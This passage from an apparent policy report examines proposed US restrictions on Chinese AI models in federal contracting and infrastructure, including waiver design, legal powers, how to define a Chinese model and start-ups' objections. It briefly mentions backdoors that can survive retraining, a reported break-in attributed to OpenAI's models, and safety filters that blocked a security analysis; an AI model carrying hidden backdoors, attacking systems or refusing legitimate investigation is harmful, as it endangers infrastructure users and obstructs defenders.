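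The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work, with what Bot Mutiny calls a "narrow waiver process". Suppose the furniture retailer sells chairs to a federal office and its Qwen chatbot answers the office's emails about delivery. If the ban covers only work done for the contract, the retailer could have a person answer those emails and keep the chatbot for other customers. If it covers everything a contractor does, the retailer would have to replace the chatbot or give up the sale.

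Congress chose the broader approach for Huawei and ZTE in 2018. Agencies may not contract with a company that uses the two firms' equipment as an important part of its systems, even if the equipment has nothing to do with federal work. IANS and Smalley both use the phrase "federal contract work", which suggests that the chairmen want the narrower version. Cotton's proposal to bar contractors from using Chinese models could easily mean the broader one. CNBC, quoted by Slashdot, reported that the administration might consider procurement bans that cover private companies serving the government.

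The difference could matter a lot for Composer 2. SpaceX, one of the government's largest contractors, has bought Cursor in a deal that CNBC put at $60 billion. SpaceX could comply with a narrow rule by having its engineers use a different model for work on government rockets, but under a broad rule it might have to stop offering any model built on Kimi to anyone.

Waivers would need to be narrow but quick. CAISI has to run Chinese models to test them, and investigators may need to use them after an attack. Safety filters on leading American models reportedly blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the July break-in by OpenAI's models, according to People's Daily's *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper had an obvious reason to highlight this, but a federal agency could run into the same problem when nobody is available to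 sign a waiver.

### Power stations, water systems and allies

The chairmen's infrastructure proposal covers only the high-risk functions of infrastructure companies. A water utility could reasonably use Qwen to sort billing complaints, but it should be much more cautious about letting any model adjust chlorine levels, because a backdoor that testers missed could hurt people. The proposal is most convincing for functions like chlorine control, where a mistake is dangerous and a cheaper model saves little.

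Private companies and local governments own most American infrastructure, and no single agency regulates it. Federal regulators already set binding cybersecurity rules for the main electricity grid and important pipelines, so they could probably extend those rules to AI models. But a reliable ban for water systems would probably need an act of Congress. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew a requirement for states to check water systems' cybersecurity after three states and two industry groups challenged it in court.

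The Commerce Department could also use its existing power to prohibit transactions involving technology from foreign adversaries, which it used in 2024 to ban Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. This power would be difficult to apply to free model weights because the emergency-powers law behind it generally protects the exchange of "informational materials". A developer could argue in court that this protection covers a file of numbers on a public website.

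Cooperation with allies could begin without any new law. CAISI already tests models with its British counterpart, and Japan's institute has tested GLM-5.3. If the three used the same tests, they could divide up new releases and publish results sooner. A shared provenance standard would also let a company give the American and Japanese governments the same list. Allies would find it harder to agree on restrictions, although Australia and Taiwan both barred DeepSeek from government use in early 2025. Countries that worry about relying on China may also worry about relying on Amazon, so American officials would have more success offering test results than telling them which models to buy.

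### What counts as a Chinese model

Exclusions require a yes-or-no answer about each model, and companies have made that difficult by building on each other's work. Here is how three possible definitions would treat four kinds of model:

| Model | Final developer is in China | Includes Chinese weights | Chinese developer did most of the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb's fine-tuned Qwen | No | Yes | Yes |
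| Composer 2 | No | Yes | No |
| American model trained on DeepSeek's answers | No | No | No |
| Meta's Llama, fine-tuned in Shanghai | Yes | No | No |

The first definition would be simple to apply but would miss Airbnb's and Anysphere's models, which are the cases that worry the chairmen. It would also cover an American model that a Shanghai company had slightly adjusted. That might be justified, since someone could add a backdoor during the adjustment.

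A rule based on computing would be easy to get around. Under a 50 percent limit, Composer 2 would already be exempt by Anysphere's estimate, and any other company could qualify by using as much computing for further training as the original developer had used, even if the extra training was useless. The amount of computing is also a poor measure of risk, because a backdoor can survive a lot of later training.

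The second definition, based on weights, seems the best of the three because weights can carry hidden behaviour and an examiner with both models' weight files can usually check whether it applies. It would treat Composer 2 as Chinese even if Anysphere's training had removed every problem, so the waiver process could take account of strong test results. Models trained only on a Chinese model's answers would not be restricted, but that training would still have to be disclosed. The government could also apply the first definition to models that a Chinese company was the last to change.

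### The start-ups' letter and the cost of waiting

The best-known objection to restrictions came four months before the report, on 22 July, when nearly 200 American start-ups in the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump, Lutnick and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The signatories included the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, according to *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026). They asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, which they warned would kill hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI.

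The administration was then considering tighter rules in response to Kimi K3. The start-ups specifically asked it to preserve access to K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, according to *200家硅谷初创联名反对白宫政府封禁中国开源AI模型* (2026), an account of their letter by the Chinese technology site IT之家. They wanted good American open models as well as continued access to foreign ones. They argued that cutting off foreign models would impose a "tax on intelligence" on American start-ups while competitors abroad kept using them, and would not stop the models from spreading.

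This is a strong argument against a national ban. A company in Berlin could build a cheap product on Kimi and undercut an American competitor that had to use a more expensive model. How much harm a ban would do is less certain. Many start-ups could switch to another open model, and Ergo has been an alternative since December. The signatories also save money by using Chinese models, so they had an incentive to predict disaster.

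The argument is much weaker against the chairmen's reported proposals. Their exclusions cover federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk infrastructure, so most private companies could keep using Chinese models. A start-up that sells scheduling software only to dentists would be unaffected, but one that also sells to the Army might have to maintain two versions, and could decide that dropping Kimi altogether was cheaper. A narrow federal rule could therefore change private products too, though the choice would remain with the company.

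Nvidia, Microsoft and other large companies published their letter defending open-weight AI two days later. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports 32 signatories, including OpenAI, which was missing from an earlier account of the letter. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions, but acknowledged that modified models are hard to trace. This supports the chairmen's first finding, but also means an exclusion would be hard to enforce against a supplier that hid its base model.

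The chairmen answer calls for patience mainly by arguing that acting late costs more. "We should not wait five years", they write, to find that much of the country runs on Chinese models and needs another expensive removal programme. They are clearly right about record-keeping. An engineer can write down a base model's name in a minute when she downloads it. If she leaves the company without doing so, her successors may need weeks of testing to identify it.

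For exclusions, the answer depends on the use. Suppose that avoiding a Chinese model costs a company an extra $50,000 a year for three years, and replacing one later costs $500,000, the figure assumed earlier for DoorDash's hardest case. Avoiding it from the start is cheaper only if the chance of having to replace it within those three years is above:

3 × $50,000 / $500,000 = 30 percent

DoorDash could reasonably take that chance with its code reviews, especially since it will probably change models within three years. A water utility also has to consider the harm a bad model could do before anyone replaced it, so it should avoid the risk even at a much lower probability.

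CNAS (2026) takes a position between the start-ups and those who want the strictest limits. In August, it argued against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks, and called for better evidence for government and industry. It also wants Washington to weaken Chinese AI developers directly. The government could collect the evidence without trying to weaken those developers, and could start by having its own agencies ask every supplier which base models its products use.
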